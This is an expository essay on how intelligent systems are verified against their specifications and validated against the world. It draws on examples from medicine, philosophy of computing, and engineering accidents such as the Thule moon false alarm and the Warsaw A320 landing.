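# Internal and external validation of intelligent systems: checking a system against its specification and against the world

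## The two questions, and the words used for them

Internal validation and external validation are two kinds of check on an intelligent system, meaning a machine or program that takes in information and acts or gives advice based on it. Internal validation compares the system with its own specification, its design model, or data from the same source its developers used to build it. External validation compares the system, or the picture of the world it relies on, with the conditions in which people will use it. A system can pass every internal check and still fail in use, because its builders had to decide in advance which features of the world it would take into account.

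*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) gives traffic lights as an example. Many lights change when a metal detector under the street registers a waiting vehicle. Bicycles often fail to trigger the detector because they contain too little iron. The detector responds to as much metal as its makers intended, and the light changes whenever the detector responds, so the equipment is not broken. Smith also once saw a tractor caught halfway across an intersection when the cross street's light turned green, because the lights were timed for faster vehicles.

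Four terms help to locate the fault. A *specification* states what the system must do, in terms of the inputs it receives and the outputs it controls. The traffic light's specification might say that an approach must turn green within ninety seconds of its detector's signal passing a certain level. A *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the world, whether or not the system can sense it directly, such as that everyone who waits gets a turn to cross. A *domain assumption* is a claim about the world that must be true if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement. Here, the assumption is that everyone who waits has enough metal with them to trigger the detector. The tractor violated another assumption, that whatever enters the intersection will clear it in a certain number of seconds. A *representation* is the model of the world, written by designers or learned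 from data, on which the system acts. The traffic light represents a road user as a quantity of metal moving at a typical speed. Smith's general point was that every such model must leave things out.

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm reduced the matter to two questions. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. For the traffic light, the answer to the first question is yes, but answering the second requires someone to observe who uses the street.

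Easterbrook (2010), in *The Difference between Verification and Validation*, reprinted a definition drafted for NASA in the 1990s, in which verification checks the software against the specification and validation checks whether the specification captures what the customer needs. Easterbrook called verification relatively objective and validation "extremely subjective". The bicycle case suggests that this overstates the contrast, because although whether cyclists ought to count is a judgement, an afternoon of testing would show whether a bicycle triggers the detector.

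### Verification and validation in engineering

Boehm's questions are clearer than the official definitions. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on safety-related software, compares several of them. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines validation as confirmation that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, which sounds like Boehm's second question. But a note to that definition defines software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification, which is his first question. The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, which takes its wording from the ISO 9000 quality management standards, links validation to user needs instead. If the traffic light's specification left out bicycles, one engineer could therefore call the light "validated" under the IEC 61508 note,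 and another could deny it under the Vocabulary's definition.

The chapter also notes that neither definition provides a name for software that meets its written specification and then acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover. It explains that the definitions developed around a different situation, in which Company X sells a box for a general task and Company Y wants to use it in a particular system. Company X verifies that the box does the task at all, and Company Y validates it under the conditions of its own system. This arrangement fits a hospital buying a risk model from a vendor rather well, but it fits less well when the trouble comes from a circumstance that neither company foresaw, because nobody can list an unforeseen circumstance as an intended use.

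Practitioners have noticed that the distinction between verification and validation has blurred. Armstrong (2011) tried to restore it in a talk to systems engineers, *Validation: Losing its Differentiation*, by tying verification to whether engineers tested what they were supposed to test, and validation to whether they tested the right things.

Field use can expose failures of either sort. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the failure of Remote Agent, a NASA program for running a spacecraft without ground control. After a year of extensive testing, it froze when it first took charge of the Deep Space One probe. Two parts of the program, running at the same time, were each waiting for the other. The timing that produced this deadlock never arose in the tests. The program had a defect by its designers' own standards, rather than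 a faulty representation of space.

### Internal and external validation in medicine

Medical statisticians use "internal" and "external" to describe where the test data come from. They evaluate clinical prediction models, which are formulas or programs that estimate a patient's risk from characteristics such as age and blood pressure. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as evaluation on the same data, or the same data source, that developers used to build the model. External validation uses a different sample. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), this sample usually consists of patients from the same place at a later time (temporal validation) or from another place (geographic validation).

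An internal check guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the patients it was trained on. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial. They repeatedly drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and fitted a model to each to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. They then scored each model on the same patients it was fitted to, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In small samples the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were usually too high. A model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815.

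The common remedy is to hold some patients back, train the model on the rest and score it on the held-out patients. Collins and colleagues prefer resampling methods, which waste less data. Developers often call the held-out patients an independent test set, a label Collins and colleagues reject because both portions come from one dataset. After a random split, the two portions share the same hospitals, machines, years and record-keeping habits, and differ in little except the identity of the patients. If the model has learned some peculiarity of those hospitals, that peculiarity will also be in the test set and will raise the score. For this reason, the glossary in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting prediction models, lists the train-test split under internal validation.

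Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that researchers had trained to detect hip fractures on 17,587 X-ray images from 6,768 patients. On a random held-out set it reached an AUROC of 0.78. This dropped to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture cases with non-fracture cases matched on age, sex, body mass, pain and recent falls. When they also matched the cases on hospital variables, including the scanner's make and model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Much of the network's apparent ability to detect fractures seems to have come from recognising which patients went to which scanner. The 0.78 was still a correct measurement, and it should hold wherever patients and scanners are paired in the same way, but the held-out set could not show where that would be.

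Models tend to score lower on outside data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their model on an outside dataset. In studies that reported both internal and external results, the AUROC was often lower on the outside data, by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

The medical terms match Boehm's questions only approximately. Internal validation corresponds to the first question if we treat the data a model is built from as its specification. External validation in the medical sense bears on the second question only to the extent that the new patients resemble those whom doctors will use the model on. Data from next year's patients at the same hospital count as external, but may provide a lot of information about that hospital and little about any other. Collins and colleagues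 warn in particular against datasets chosen mainly because they were easy to get.

Machine learning adds to the confusion because "validation" there often means tuning, the stage at which developers adjust a model's settings before the final test. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep learning for medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. A doctor who reads that a model performed well "in validation" may therefore be looking at a score from before the final test.

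### Internal and external validity in experiments

The third vocabulary describes studies, and it is the oldest of those that use "internal" and "external". Campbell and Stanley (1963) used it to discuss research on teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. In their account, internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment, and external validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the result extends to.

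Suppose a city fits a new controller to the lights at one intersection and the queues get shorter. If the schools closed in the same week, the holiday may explain the change. Campbell and Stanley call this threat "history" and list it among eight threats to internal validity. Whether the controller would also shorten queues at an intersection with more bicycles is a question of external validity. Campbell and Stanley list four threats to external validity, including the possibility that drivers behaved differently because they knew about the trial.

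Internal validity therefore has no counterpart in Boehm's pair. It is a quality of evidence, and evidence on either of Boehm's questions can lack it. The city's trial is an external check because it tests the controller on a real street, but its internal validity is poor because of the school holiday. External validity is closer to Boehm's second question, but it applies to a finding, whereas external validation applies to a system. Campbell and Stanley observed that the two kinds of validity often conflict, as they do in the choice between a test track and a busy road. They also thought the question of external validity was "never completely answerable". Van Calster and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about prediction models, because patients differ between places, clinicians measure things differently, and both change over time.

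### From written rules to learned representations

The two questions were easier to keep separate when people could read the representation. Expert systems, the leading form of applied artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s, consisted largely of if-then rules that specialists had helped to write. One of them, ONCOCIN, advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules. The program grouped the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, listed every combination of their conditions, and looked for combinations with two conflicting answers or none. The rules for one drug's dose had three conditions, which made eight combinations. Two combinations had no rule, and a third had two rules that gave different doses. The program could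 display a missing rule in English, leaving the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

That is a pure form of internal validation, but it still needed outside knowledge. A check based on logic alone would report the lack of a rule for pregnant men as a gap, so an expert had to identify which gaps were real.

For the second question, developers could compare the system's advice with that of specialists. Yu, Fagan and colleagues did this for MYCIN, a program that chose antibiotics, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten prescriptions for each: one from MYCIN, one from the doctors who had treated the patient, and eight from Stanford physicians and a student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, against an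 average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN's choices also covered the treatable organism in all ten cases, a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, the study included only ten patients, all from one county hospital, and MYCIN worked from summaries that a person had written. Yu and colleagues left open how MYCIN would affect patient care.

A learned system has no list of rules to tabulate. Its representation is implicit in numbers that a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples, and the TRIPOD+AI guideline notes that sometimes even the predictors a model uses remain unclear. The hip-fracture network has no explicit rule such as "if the image comes from this scanner, raise the risk", and researchers could only infer something like this from how the scores changed when they changed the comparison. Most learned systems also lack a detailed specification.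 Easterbrook remarked that definitions of validation built around specifications make little sense for climate models, which lack one too. Kanal (2019), in *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, summed up the checking of expert systems in a few definitions and a list of tools, but for modern systems found only scattered methods, each specific to one application or algorithm.

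Much then depends on which data the testers choose. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which people built or tested a system and the data it receives in use. It affected EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the score's average estimate in British and Irish records rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. But patients had become older and surgical care had improved, so the same characteristics no longer carried the same risk.

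An *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and road types, in which an automated vehicle's developers intend it to work. It turns some of their domain assumptions into a published boundary. Developers can narrow the external question by excluding conditions such as snow, but somebody must then check that the car detects when snow starts to fall.

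## What a proof of correctness says about the world

The most rigorous form of internal validation is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Unlike a test, which covers one case at a time, a proof covers every case the specification describes, so in principle it can rule out a rare fault such as the deadlock that froze Remote Agent. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about how much such a proof can establish about a machine operating in the world.

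### Smith's argument

*The Limits of Correctness*, which Smith wrote for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960 the radar station at Thule, Greenland, part of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar picked up the rising moon.

Two months earlier, Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960) had described what the designers expected the radar to see. The antennas sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A missile would cross the lower fan and, seconds later, the upper one, and its echoes would reveal its position and speed. The radar had a range of up to 3,000 nautical miles. The moon is about seventy times as far away, but it still returned an echo. The US Air Defense Command's official *History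 of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that the moon entered the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. It set off the highest level of alarm at the command centre in Colorado.

According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radars "worked up to every specification". The official history says that staff treated the alarm as false because it was not followed by predictions of where the missiles would land. Smith credits common sense: the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

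Smith's argument starts from how people build such systems. Designers form a model of the problem, then write a program in the model's terms. A program that administers a drug might treat the rate at which a patient absorbs it as a number proportional to body weight. The model ignores nearly everything else about the patient, because nobody could reason with a description that left nothing out. But the program acts on the whole patient rather than the model, so any feature the designers ignored can affect what happens next.

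A proof of correctness does not deal with that danger. It shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification, but people write both in terms of the same model. Smith gives the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors. The specification says only that A times B must equal C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14 despite a valid proof of its correctness, because its author forgot to exclude such answers. If the author then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", meaning that two formal descriptions agree with each other.

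Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Logicians have a precise account, called model theory, of how programs and descriptions relate to the model. Smith held that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world, and that systems commonly fail there. The problem with the moon at Thule lay between the model and the world, so a proof about how the software related to its model would not have addressed it.

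More careful specification helps only up to a point. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. A refrigerator that flings out projectiles when somebody opens the door could still satisfy the contract, and a good refrigerator would violate it if the customer put a running toaster inside. Fixing the second fault would require describing how people may use the refrigerator, which means modelling part of the kitchen as well.

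Smith advised anyone validating a system to try it where people will use it, for a substantial time, and to leave room for it to fail. He considered a proof "at best added insurance". Simulation could not replace the trial either, because a simulator is built from a model.

The later history of the warning system fits this advice. ADC records that after the moon incident, the system gave false reports because of electrical interference, which engineers traced to passing vehicles and to signal generators used in maintenance. Then satellites and their fragments set off alarms at Thule and at a second station in Alaska. Engineers corrected each problem after it appeared in operation. Writing a formal specification might have led someone to ask what else reflects radar, and Smith agreed that trying to construct a proof often exposes muddled thinking about the model, but the proof could have been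 completed without that question.

### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

Smith accepted that a proof can establish how a program relates to a model. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof cannot establish anything about a program running on a physical machine.

*Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) attacked a view that some founders of the field had stated. *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a note by the computer scientist John McCarthy, calls a program "a mathematical object" and compares debugging by trial to checking a theorem by substituting numbers. Tony Hoare had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. Fetzer replied that this view confuses two meanings of "program". Deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure. But a program in a computer's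 memory causes physical events, and people can know what it will do only with some uncertainty, as with other physical facts. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

The article provoked angry letters and some careful ones. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, summarised the exchange for mathematicians. Bevier and two co-authors gave up the claim to certainty and described verification as a physical science that makes accurate predictions about running programs. They argued that the gap between program and machine becomes very small at the level of circuits, and that denying any relation between a physical AND gate and the logical function "and" would mean denying that mathematics can describe anything physical. Dobson and Randell thought that verification researchers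 had oversold their work and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence for explanation. They argued that a proof rules out certain kinds of error and so gives people a reason to believe that a program will run correctly.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin gave a shorter reply in *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety. He pointed out that verification compares a program with a specification, which Fetzer's argument left out. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, and the proof takes one line. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, though such a specification gives no assurance.

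Barwise himself argued that verification is applied mathematics and has the same limits as the rest of the field. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and usually there is no proof that it fits. Barwise thought that Fetzer's opponents often forgot this and confused the model with the thing it models, an error he named the Fallacy of Identification. But he also thought that models of computers fit unusually well, because people built the machines and understand how programs act in them. The user and the surroundings are much harder to model. Barwise therefore distinguished program correctness, which concerns whether the machine carries out a given algorithm, from computer system correctness, which concerns whether it does the intended job in the world.

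Experience since then supports that separation. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, reports that developers still test seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware), even though they have fully verified its functions. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that it offers programmers what its designers intended. Paulson adds that researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of a verified compiler, and that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code.

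Fetzer was right that a proof gives no certainty about a physical machine, and anyone validating a system should keep testing the machine itself. But an engineer's calculations for a bridge give no certainty about the physical bridge either, and they are still useful. Manufacturers also narrow the gap between chips and their mathematical model by building chips to match the model and discarding those that don't. Smith's gap, between the model and the world, is harder to close because most of what a system has to deal with, like the moon at Thule, was not built to match a model.

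### Ladkin's reply to Smith

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, had already discussed Smith's argument in detail. He agreed that, for programs in general, a proof does not guarantee that the system does what people intend, and said that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this. But he objected to the argument that this must be true of every system because every system rests on a model and every model distorts.

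Ladkin argued first that "model" covers two different things. One is a separate object, which Ladkin calls a facsimile, such as the one-tenth scale aeroplane that engineers put in a wind tunnel to study airflow. It shares some properties with the real aeroplane and differs in others, so one can ask how well it matches. The other is a description that leaves things out. The statement that a bowl holds five oranges omits their colour and weight but is exactly true of the bowl. Smith had written that every abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, and Ladkin replied that leaving something out does not misdescribe what remains.

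He supported this with the philosopher George Berkeley's objection to John Locke's theory of perception. If designers knew the world only through facsimiles, they could never compare a facsimile with the world to tell whether it was a good one. Since they can, they must have some direct access to the world, and in some cases they could describe what they find there in the specification without using a facsimile. The argument does not show that this access is ever complete, but Ladkin needed such direct descriptions to be possible only in some cases.

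Ladkin next argued that a specification can be conditional. Smith had doubted that anyone could formally specify much about human behaviour. Ladkin answered that a specification can say what the system will do *if* the operator follows the stated procedure, and noted that parts of the flight crew manual for the Airbus A320 already had a formal specification. A specification can allow for hardware failure in a similar way. Let P be what the system must do when its hardware works. The designers then prove "either the hardware has failed or P", which remains true when a chip burns out. Ladkin insisted that this was "more than a cheap trick", because if P does not hold, the users know to call a hardware engineer and not the programmers.

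A second false missile warning came in June 1980. National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes a computer that sent out routine messages, which normally reported zero missile launches. When a 46-cent chip failed, some of the zeros became twos, and the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Ladkin's either-or statement would still have been true, since the hardware had failed. But the Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design", and a proof that took the design as its specification could not have revealed that fault.

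Ladkin's last point was that what a proof can show depends on the logical form of the requirement. If the requirement is purely mathematical, for instance that a program return the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, the specification can state exactly what people want, and the proof shows that the program meets that requirement, subject only to the hardware clause. For a drug dispenser or a missile warning system, the match between what the users intend and what the system does "may not be precisely ascertained". Ladkin called requirements "the logical weak point" and knew of no device that protects against a wrong requirement in the way the hardware clause protects against a broken chip.

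### What remains of Smith's claim

Ladkin's distinction refutes the claim that abstraction always falsifies. It weakens Smith's conclusion less, because a true statement can still contain too little information to act on. The statement that a bowl holds five oranges can be exactly true without indicating whether they are fit to eat. At Thule, something in the sky really was returning radar pulses, and the error was to infer a missile from the echo.

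A conditional specification would not have removed that error, but it would have made it easier to see. Suppose the designers had proved that "if everything that crosses both fans is a missile, the system reports an attack only when there is one." The proof would have remained valid on 5 October, when the moon crossed both fans and made the condition false. The condition is a domain assumption, so the evidence for it has to come from observing the sky. Once it is written down, a reader who knows some astronomy can object to it. The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave built a framework on stating such assumptions explicitly.

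Some of Smith's other claims are out of date or were too broad. He reported that proofs could then handle programs of at most several hundred lines, a limit that the seL4 kernel has long since passed. Ladkin observed that the lack of a theory of the model's relation to the world in 1985 did not show that such a theory was impossible. Smith's remark about simulation holds for a simulator built on the same assumptions as the program, but is less convincing for one that engineers have fitted to independent measurements. His central claim was that a proof that a program meets its specification gives no evidence that the specification describes enough of the world. This still holds wherever a requirement concerns people, vehicles, patients or missiles. A person validating such a system can follow Ladkin by separating the purely mathematical requirements from the rest and writing down the conditions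 under which the rest should hold.

### Models of open systems

A similar dispute arose in the earth sciences, where models are used for prediction, not control. In the early 1990s, American agencies wanted assurance about computer models of the ground beneath Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a proposed site for nuclear waste. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that this is impossible for any model of a natural system.

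Their main reason was that natural systems are open, meaning that factors outside the description can always affect the result. They imagine an author who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the author is out because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete rather than false, and no one could have completed it in advance. A groundwater model is open for a more technical reason. It needs figures such as the porosity of the rock for every block of ground, typically metres to kilometres across, but scientists measure them at a much smaller scale and in only some places. Drilling enough holes to measure everything might change the flow of the water.

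A model can agree with observations and still be false, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

Oreskes and colleagues also criticised a common practice that resembles the train-test split in medicine. Modellers adjusted a model to one part of the data and then "verified" it on the other part. The model usually fit the second part poorly, so they adjusted it again, and the data that should have tested it became part of the fitting. In a review of five studies that later checked models' forecasts, no model had accurately predicted the future, usually because it misrepresented the system or because conditions had changed.

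They proposed that scientists speak of *confirmation*, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests. On this view, somebody validating a system should test it in varied circumstances, including some unlike those expected, and report which observations it agreed with, how closely, and where the agreement stops. They suggested in passing that the same limits apply to many artificial intelligence models, and their notes cite Fetzer on computer programs.

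The logical part of this argument applies to every claim about nature, even those nobody seriously doubts, so it cannot be used to tell a good model from a bad one. The points about cancelling errors and repeated adjustment are more useful, because an investigator can look for both. The argument is compatible with external validation in the sense of comparing a system with its conditions of use, but not with treating a favourable comparison as proof. Much of the disagreement was over the meaning of "validation". Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some ecologists called it essential and others called it impossible.

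### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. They usually know from the start that the model is false, because they have deliberately simplified it.

She calls a model adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate for a *type* of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. One of her examples is a model meant to predict whether the rise in sea level during a hurricane will pass a dangerous height at certain places within 48 hours. In this type of use, trained forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center apply the model by their usual method in ordinary circumstances, including a working power supply and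 a climate like today's.

A model's adequacy therefore depends jointly on the part of the world it represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to users who find them too complex. A simplification may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but magnify the errors of another. Cancelling errors troubled Oreskes and colleagues, but Parker accepts them if they cancel reliably in the intended type of use, though success there may then be little evidence of success in any other.

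On this view, somebody validating a system must specify the five things and then look for evidence about that combination. A direct test examines a sample of real uses of the intended type, and its strength depends on how large the sample is and whether the cases were chosen at random or were unusually easy. Where a direct test is impossible or dangerous, validation has to rely on indirect tests. For example, scientists can't safely wait for a leak at a nuclear reactor to test a model of how radioactive material would spread. They can try the model on other materials in other places, but success over flat ground is weak evidence if the land around the reactor is hilly.

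One objection is that such an assessment is too demanding and will often leave people unsure whether a model is adequate. Parker replies that they can consider an easier purpose, such as showing which changes in climate are possible instead of predicting which will occur, and that any remaining doubt reflects the state of the evidence. Wallis (2026) raises another objection in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, arguing from a case in microbiome research that the standard can work badly for data when the people who produce them are not the people who use them. Developers who release a general-purpose system face a similar difficulty, because they do not know all the purposes it will serve.

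The Yucca Mountain modellers proposed that a model need only be "adequate" for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Parker's later account has the same gap. It explains how to judge a model against a purpose but not how to choose the purpose, so a developer could make almost any system count as adequate by choosing an undemanding purpose.

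The radar at Thule was meant to report an attack if one came and to stay silent otherwise. Engineers could test the second requirement directly by running the radar while no missiles were in the air and counting the alarms, which is in effect what happened in the first days of operation. Short of an actual war, they could test the first requirement only indirectly. A direct trial can expose problems that a list of assumptions misses, because the moon will rise during the trial even if nobody has considered it. But the trial has to last long enough for the troublesome event to occur, which may take years if the event is rare.

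## Stating the assumptions a system depends on

Developers can also examine a system's domain assumptions before any trial. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how these assumptions fit together with the specification and the requirement. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues such as control. Their framework comes down to one line:

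W, S ⊢ R

W, S ⊢ R means that the domain assumptions W and the specification S together logically entail the requirement R. Internal validation checks whether a program satisfies S, and external validation checks whether W is true.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The passengers require it to stop at the floor they asked for. The controlling computer cannot observe the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off, set its direction, and read a sensor at each floor. The developers therefore need some facts about lifts. The sensor is on when the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it. When the motor switches off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts. The specification can then require the computer to run the motor upwards until the floor's sensor comes on and then switch it off, so the car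 halts 0.25 inches below the floor.

Suppose the brake wears and the car travels 11 inches after the motor stops. It halts 2.75 inches above the floor, where somebody may trip. The program still switches the motor off at the right moment, so comparing it with its specification will not reveal a fault, and somebody has to measure how far the car travels after the motor stops.

Jackson insisted that W and S entail R, which is stricter than the statement "if W and S are true, then R is true". That statement might hold because of a fact that nobody wrote down. Entailment allows only the listed facts, so a developer who cannot complete the deduction learns that something is missing. Sometimes no program can supply what is missing. For example, a customer may want the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. The computer cannot tell which passenger made the request,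 so somebody must change the equipment.

Assumptions and requirements can look alike because both describe the world. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on Zave and Jackson's definitions, separates them by grammatical mood. An assumption is in the indicative and describes the world as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", while a requirement is in the optative, the mood of wishes. Jackson adds that the assumptions must describe the world after the system has gone into operation. A new system may change traffic patterns and people's habits, so an assumption that was true during design can become false.

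Assumptions also differ in reliability. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes properties that follow from natural laws, hypotheses that might fail (for example, that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and expectations about what people will do. People may need a written procedure or training to meet these expectations.

The formula cannot show whether the requirement is a good one. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives the example of a railway crossing where the gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. If the gate takes 10 seconds to close and trains travel slower than 20 metres per second, the requirement follows. But the requirement doesn't mention cars, so one could still be on the tracks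 when the gate comes down.

When a deduction fails, Godfrey and colleagues offer three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Adding an assumption is the easiest because it takes only a sentence, but it makes the system safer only if the assumption is true.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 carrying 70 people landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. The accident is now a standard example in requirements engineering, and the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives enough detail to apply the formula to it.

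The A320 slows down on a runway using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, so that more of the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine exhaust forwards. Ground spoilers or reversers that deployed in flight could cause a crash, so the A320's computers keep both locked until the aircraft has landed. The requirement is therefore that these devices work when the aircraft is rolling along the runway but not when it is in the air.

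The designers had to define "on the ground" by what sensors could detect. They chose wheel speed and the compression of the shock absorbers in the two main landing gears, which indicates weight on the wheels. The table gives the conditions from the official report and the time after the right wheels first touched the runway.

| Device | Condition for operation | What happened at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
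| Ground spoilers | Both shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both main gears turning faster than 72 knots | Fully extended after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both shock absorbers compressed | Reached full operation after 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main gears turning faster than 80% of a reference speed set by the computer | Began to work after about 13 seconds |

For the thrust reversers, the argument runs as follows:

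- **S:** Once the pilot selects reverse thrust, the computer allows it exactly when switches on both main gears signal compression.
- **W:** The switches signal compression exactly when the shock absorbers are compressed, and this is the case exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
- **R:** Once the pilot selects reverse thrust, it is available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from W and S. At Warsaw the computer did what S describes, but W was false for about nine seconds because the aircraft was on the runway while its left shock absorber was not compressed. Compression continued to mean that the aircraft had landed, so the half of R that prevents reverse thrust in flight still held.

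Several conditions together made the assumption fail. The tower had reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but a storm front was crossing the airport and the wind now came from behind the aircraft. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew added speed as a precaution. At 50 feet they were flying nearly 30 knots above the reference speed of 130 knots. The pilot banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left shock absorber did not register the landing until 1,525 metres.

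Each shock absorber needs a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Even with the wings level, the system would have been delayed by about four seconds while the aircraft slowed down enough to compress the shock absorbers.

Wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, but water lay on the runway and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. Worn tyres on a wet runway can aquaplane, which means that they slide on a film of water instead of gripping the surface and spinning up. Leyman concluded that aquaplaning kept the wheels from reaching the required speed, and that the official report had underestimated its importance. The system therefore failed to detect that the aircraft was on the ground because the wings' lift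 kept weight off the wheels and the water kept them from turning fast enough.

Later accounts tend to merge these conditions. Van Lamsweerde describes the false assumption as "the plane wheels are turning" if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, and Godfrey and colleagues say that reverse thrust depended on wheel rotation. According to the official report, reverse thrust depended only on the shock absorbers. Water could still delay it indirectly by keeping the wheels from spinning up, since spinning wheels would have made the spoilers extend and press the aircraft onto its shock absorbers.

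The pilots' manual was less exact than the official report. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, quotes its description of the ground spoilers extending at "touch down" of the main landing gear, provided the pilots have set certain controls. Touchdown is an event in the world, but the computer responded to switches and wheel speeds. A pilot who read only this passage would have learned the requirement but not the assumption connecting it to the sensors. Ladkin argued that crews should have a complete and precise specification of such systems.

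The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions rather than the braking logic, but said that the design and the lack of information in the manual had influenced those decisions. The tailwind was above the permitted 10 knots, and the crew could have abandoned the landing and tried again. The tower's wind data arrived late. The manual allowed extra speed for windshear but gave no method for calculating the extra runway the aircraft would then need.

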